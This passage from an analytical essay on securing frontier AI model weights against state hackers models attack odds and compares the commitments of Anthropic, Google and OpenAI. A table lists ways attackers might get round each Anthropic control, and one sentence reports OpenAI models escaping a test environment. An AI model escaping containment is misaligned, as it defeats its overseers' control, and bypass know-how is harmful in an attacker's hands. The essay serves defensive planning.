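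For now, the limited evidence suggests that attackers gain more from AI than defenders do. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reports that Dave Chismon, a senior technical official at the NCSC, argues that attackers can use AI more freely. If an attacker's AI agent crashes a computer, the attacker loses one attempt, but a company has to make sure its own agent doesn't shut down something customers need, so it will often want a person to approve each change. Over the summer, software makers released fixes at a record rate without a comparable rise in attacks, but two months later the NCSC reported a marked rise.

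These are judgements about organisations in general, many of which are slow to install fixes. An AI developer has better models and more engineers than most, so it may benefit more from AI. But it also uses AI tools more heavily, and hackers can turn those tools against it, as they did at Binance. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), published after the Zero Energy results, says that progress in frontier models changes the risk calculation for every organisation. As a result, an AI developer can no longer assume that only a large state could find a way through its network.

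## When greater skill makes up for fewer attempts, and what this means for defence

China could be better than North Korea at breaking into any given company and still be less likely to do it in a given year, because it might try much less often. Suppose a state makes n independent attempts on a company each year, and each attempt has the same chance q of succeeding. The chance that they all fail is (1 − q)^n, so the chance of at least one success is

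yearly chance = 1 − (1 − q)^n.

If its premises are true, the lower-bound argument sets a minimum for China's q. It doesn't set one for n, because n depends on willingness, so it doesn't set one for the yearly chance either.

When q is small, the yearly chance depends almost entirely on n × q, the number of successes a state can expect in a year. China is then at least as likely as North Korea to succeed in a given year only if

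n(China) × q(China) ≥ n(North Korea) × q(North Korea).

If China makes a fifth as many attempts, for example, each one has to be about five times as likely to succeed.

### A worked example

These numbers are illustrative, not estimates. Binance counted 57 blocked threats in 2026 and suffered one theft. If North Korea made 58 attempts a year, each with a 1 in 58 chance of success (about 1.7 per cent), its chance of at least one success in a year would be 63.5 per cent. A stronger state that was twice as likely to succeed on each attempt, but made only 12 attempts a year, would have a chance of about 34 per cent.

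In this example, the stronger state is more likely to succeed on each attempt, so North Korea is a lower bound on capability. But North Korea is nearly twice as likely to succeed at least once during the year, so it is not a lower bound on that probability. To match it, the stronger state would need either to make 29 attempts instead of 12, or to raise its chance of success per attempt to about 8 per cent, nearly five times North Korea's.

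| Chance of success per attempt | Attempts a year needed to match North Korea's 63.5 per cent |
|---|---|
| 1.7 per cent (North Korea in the example) | 58 |
| 3.4 per cent | 29 |
| 10 per cent | 10 |
| 25 per cent | 4 |
| 50 per cent | 2 |

If Jeffrey Ladish is right that the most advanced states can compromise almost any target, their success rates belong near the bottom of the table. Such a state's restraint would then protect a company only if the state made almost no attempts.

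A developer also has to consider what the thief would do with the model. China could make much more use of it than North Korea could, so a 34 per cent chance of Chinese theft could be worse than a 63.5 per cent chance of North Korean theft.

### How far to trust the example

The example uses Binance because hackers robbed it, which makes North Korea's success rate look too high. The thefts from large exchanges since February 2025 suggest that a typical one has a yearly chance of roughly 18 per cent of being robbed. If a typical exchange also faced 58 attempts a year, North Korea's chance per attempt would be about 0.34 per cent, a fifth of the figure for Binance. The stronger state would still need 29 attempts to match North Korea. But its yearly chance of success with 12 attempts would fall from 34 per cent to about 8 per cent, so the example is more reliable for comparing the two states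 than for estimating a company's risk.

The comparison depends on what we count as an attempt. Binance published its count in early November, as The Korea Times reported, so it covers only about ten months. Many of the 57 threats may also have been minor. Suppose only five of the 58 attempts were serious operations, and one of those succeeded. North Korea's chance of success is then 20 per cent per serious operation and 67 per cent per year. A state with the same skill that mounted 12 serious operations would reach 93 per cent, which reverses the original result. A cautious state probably makes few casual attempts, so it seems fairer to compare its attempts with North Korea's serious ones, but nobody outside Binance knows how many of those there were.

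The attempts also weren't independent, since the June infection at Binance helped the hackers in October. Dependence can help the defender too. If a method works only against companies with a particular weakness, and there is a 40 per cent chance that a company has it, then repeating the method a thousand times can't raise the yearly chance of success above 40 per cent. The formula has no such limit, so it wrongly implies that enough attempts will always succeed.

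### Counting intrusions instead

We rarely know n or q for any state, but we can sometimes count intrusions, which gives a rough measure of n × q. The closest available figures are CrowdStrike's for technology companies. In those figures, China's n × q is more than twice North Korea's if North Korea's IT workers are excluded, but North Korea's is nearly twice China's if they are included. Russia is far behind in both cases.

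The bound on probability therefore seems to hold for China, if we leave out people who took jobs under false names, but not for Russia. But the evidence is thin, because the sample may be small and CrowdStrike probably missed more of the Chinese and Russian intrusions than of the North Korean ones. A state could also get into more technology companies than any other and still have no chance of copying a frontier model's weights.

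### A minimum standard is not a sufficient one

For defence, the lower-bound argument is most useful for ruling out security designs. If China can do at least what North Korea has done, then a design that would have failed against North Korea's known intrusions would also fail against China. But a design that would have stopped all of those intrusions might still fall to a zero-day in a firewall or an engineer recruited by Chinese intelligence.

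Someone who takes the special-case view should accept the same minimum, because North Korea is itself a possible attacker. Its hackers have already got their code into OpenAI's build process, even if they didn't know it. The two views differ more on what to do beyond the minimum. On the lower-bound view, a developer should expect China and Russia to use North Korea's methods and better ones. On the special-case view, it should pay somewhat less attention to fake recruiters and more to what China and Russia are known to do, such as exploiting network equipment, recruiting insiders and staying hidden for years.

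The minimum also has to cover whole kinds of attack, because hackers change the details. Developers could easily block the particular coding assignment that the Binance engineer downloaded, but it would be more useful to test whether hackers who already control one engineer's laptop, one software package or one new employee could reach the weights.

A developer can do little about n, but it can reduce q for every attacker at once. Suppose Binance had added a second, independent layer of defence that stopped nine in ten of the attacks that got past the first. In the example, North Korea's yearly chance of success would fall from 63.5 per cent to 9.5 per cent, and the stronger state's from 34 per cent to about 4 per cent. The layer might stop a smaller share of a stronger state's attacks, though, and North Korea's record doesn't show how much smaller.

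### Testing one developer's controls

Anthropic has published enough about its security to make this test possible. Its February 2026 risk report lists ten controls on model weights, and its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes further changes since April. The table compares some of these with methods North Koreans have used. The last column is an inference from how the attacks worked.

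| North Korean method | Relevant control at Anthropic | How an attacker might get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Persuade an engineer to run a malicious download (Binance) | Employees' devices run only pre-approved software | An approved programming tool may still run an unapproved script |
| Use a stolen token to start a program (Binance) | Stolen credentials don't work from unapproved locations, and privileged logins expire hourly | Work from an employee's own computer and steal a fresh login |
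| Show every approver the same false page (Bybit) | A second employee must approve access to weights | Tamper with software that both employees rely on |
| Poison a software package (Axios) | Computing clusters block outbound traffic by default | Target a machine that needs outside access to do its job |
| Copy a terabyte over two years (South Korea's courts) | Limits on how fast data can leave | Copy slowly enough to stay under the limit |
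| Take a job under a false name | Only approved company devices can log in to systems with weights | Use the approved device that comes with the job |

As described, these controls would have made the Binance theft much harder. Binance apparently had no second layer of defence on the path the hackers took, while Anthropic requires a second person's approval and limits where a stolen credential works. But outsiders can't check the details that determine how well these controls work. For example, the approval rule would have to cover starting a program next to the weights as well as asking to read them. Anthropic has withheld part of its description of that rule. In the August edition of its risk report, it also withheld caveats on six of the ten controls without saying which six, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

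The false-identity case is the most worrying. Anthropic's protections don't aim to stop "sophisticated insiders", which it defines as anyone who has lasting access to systems that process weights, or who can request temporary access. Because the definition depends on access, not skill, the protections aren't designed to stop a North Korean who got a job on a team with that access, even though North Korea has been placing people in American companies for years.

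### What developers say they can withstand

Anthropic is the most explicit of the three big developers about which attackers it can't promise to stop. It introduced its current protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), in May 2025 as a precaution for its Claude Opus 4 model. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, commits the company to maintaining or improving them. They are supposed to protect weights against most non-state attackers, including criminal gangs and corporate spies. Anthropic's February risk report excludes from that aim "state-sponsored programs that specifically target us" and the roughly ten non-state groups that could build new attacks from zero-days.

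That exclusion covers North Korea if it targets Anthropic deliberately. But the known stages of the Binance theft needed no zero-day, and a well-organised criminal gang could have attempted them. So if ASL-3 works as Anthropic intends, it should stop most of North Korea's known methods, whoever uses them. Anthropic doesn't claim ASL-3 would stop a determined state. ai.rud.is reports that in August the company still put state attackers with new zero-day attacks out of scope, and said that no frontier developer, including Anthropic, could currently withstand them.

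When Anthropic excluded more kinds of insider in May 2025, it explained that its main concern was large numbers of people getting help with weapons, which they would be more likely to do by tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions than by stealing it. The limit therefore has little to do with what Anthropic thinks states will do. That reasoning made sense for the model's risks at the time, but it has little bearing on a state that wants the model for its own research or military.

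By April 2026, Anthropic had concluded that its Mythos model was valuable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to weights or customer data. Most teams had met their targets by early summer. The formal scope of ASL-3 didn't change, so Anthropic may now be better protected than its stated target suggests.

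Google bases its security recommendations on the goals of RAND's levels, but not on RAND's specific measures. For a model that could greatly help with cyberattacks, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) recommends "Security Level 2+", which is RAND's SL2 with extra protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. Google accepts that states might want such a model, but argues that automated defences would limit the harm from a theft and that stronger security would slow innovation too much. It recommends SL3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI research, and SL4 for one that could replace whole teams of its AI researchers.

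Google calls these levels the minimum appropriate for the industry and says its own security may often be better. It also allows itself to proceed with weaker security in some cases, for instance if its protections match those on other companies' similar models. On RAND's scale, defending against an operation like the Binance theft requires SL3 or above. SL2+ may also be enough, because its extra measures can include identity checks, isolated environments for untrusted material and exercises that imitate state hackers. But a minimum based on North Korea's record would be about SL3 for any model worth stealing, whatever the model can do.

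OpenAI doesn't identify the attackers it expects to withstand. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* lists encryption, approval by several people, restricted outgoing traffic, staff screening and regular attack exercises. Outside auditors also check the company's security against general standards such as ISO 27001. These measures are sensible, and several are close to Anthropic's. But without a stated attacker, an outsider can't tell whether a successful attack by North Korea would mean that OpenAI had missed its own target.

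OpenAI has tightened its rules as its models have improved. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development, as well as before release, once a model reaches "Critical" capability. In August 2026, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI couldn't rule out this level of hacking ability in its Astra model. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the stricter rules that followed. One rule, close to what the North Korean test requires, is that hackers who take over a single program or supporting service shouldn't be able to reach the internet or other internal networks from it. OpenAI introduced the rules largely to contain its own models, after some had escaped a test environment, but the same barriers would also obstruct an intruder. In mid-August, many Astra projects were still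 paused until OpenAI could move them to the new environments.

Outside security reviews are consistent with these modest targets. They put Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below level 3 and found possible exposure to catastrophic misuse, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026). Both companies therefore seem close to the minimum that North Korea's record implies, and well short of what RAND recommends for defending against top-priority operations by China or Russia.

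### Why developers wait for each other

Anthropic and Google both recommend security at about SL4 for models that could automate AI research, but neither promises to reach it alone. Google says the whole field must adopt it. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to pause development if it couldn't put the required protections in place. Anthropic now argues that some of those commitments make sense only if competitors match them, because it might otherwise fall behind.

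The formula gives this argument some support. Suppose three developers have similar models, and the stronger state from the example makes 12 attempts on each. If each developer has a 34 per cent chance of losing its model in a year, the chance that the state steals at least one is about 72 per cent. If one developer adds the second layer and cuts its own risk to 4 per cent, the overall chance falls only to about 59 per cent, and by less if the state redirects its attempts to the other two. The argument is much weaker when one developer is clearly ahead, because a thief who wants the best model can't get it anywhere else. Anthropic's policy partly reflects this. The company promises that if it has a model that could automate AI research and no competitor is close, it will delay development as needed to contain catastrophic risks, broadly in line with its recommendations for the industry.

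Anthropic would also base the required level of security on the strongest plausible attackers not bound by a credible safety agreement. Two parties to such an agreement wouldn't have to treat each other as threats to their weights. The security target would then depend on attackers' willingness to steal weights as well as their ability, but only where someone can enforce the agreement. The 2015 agreement on commercial hacking had no enforcement, and a developer that relaxed its defences because of a similar promise from China would be taking a large risk.
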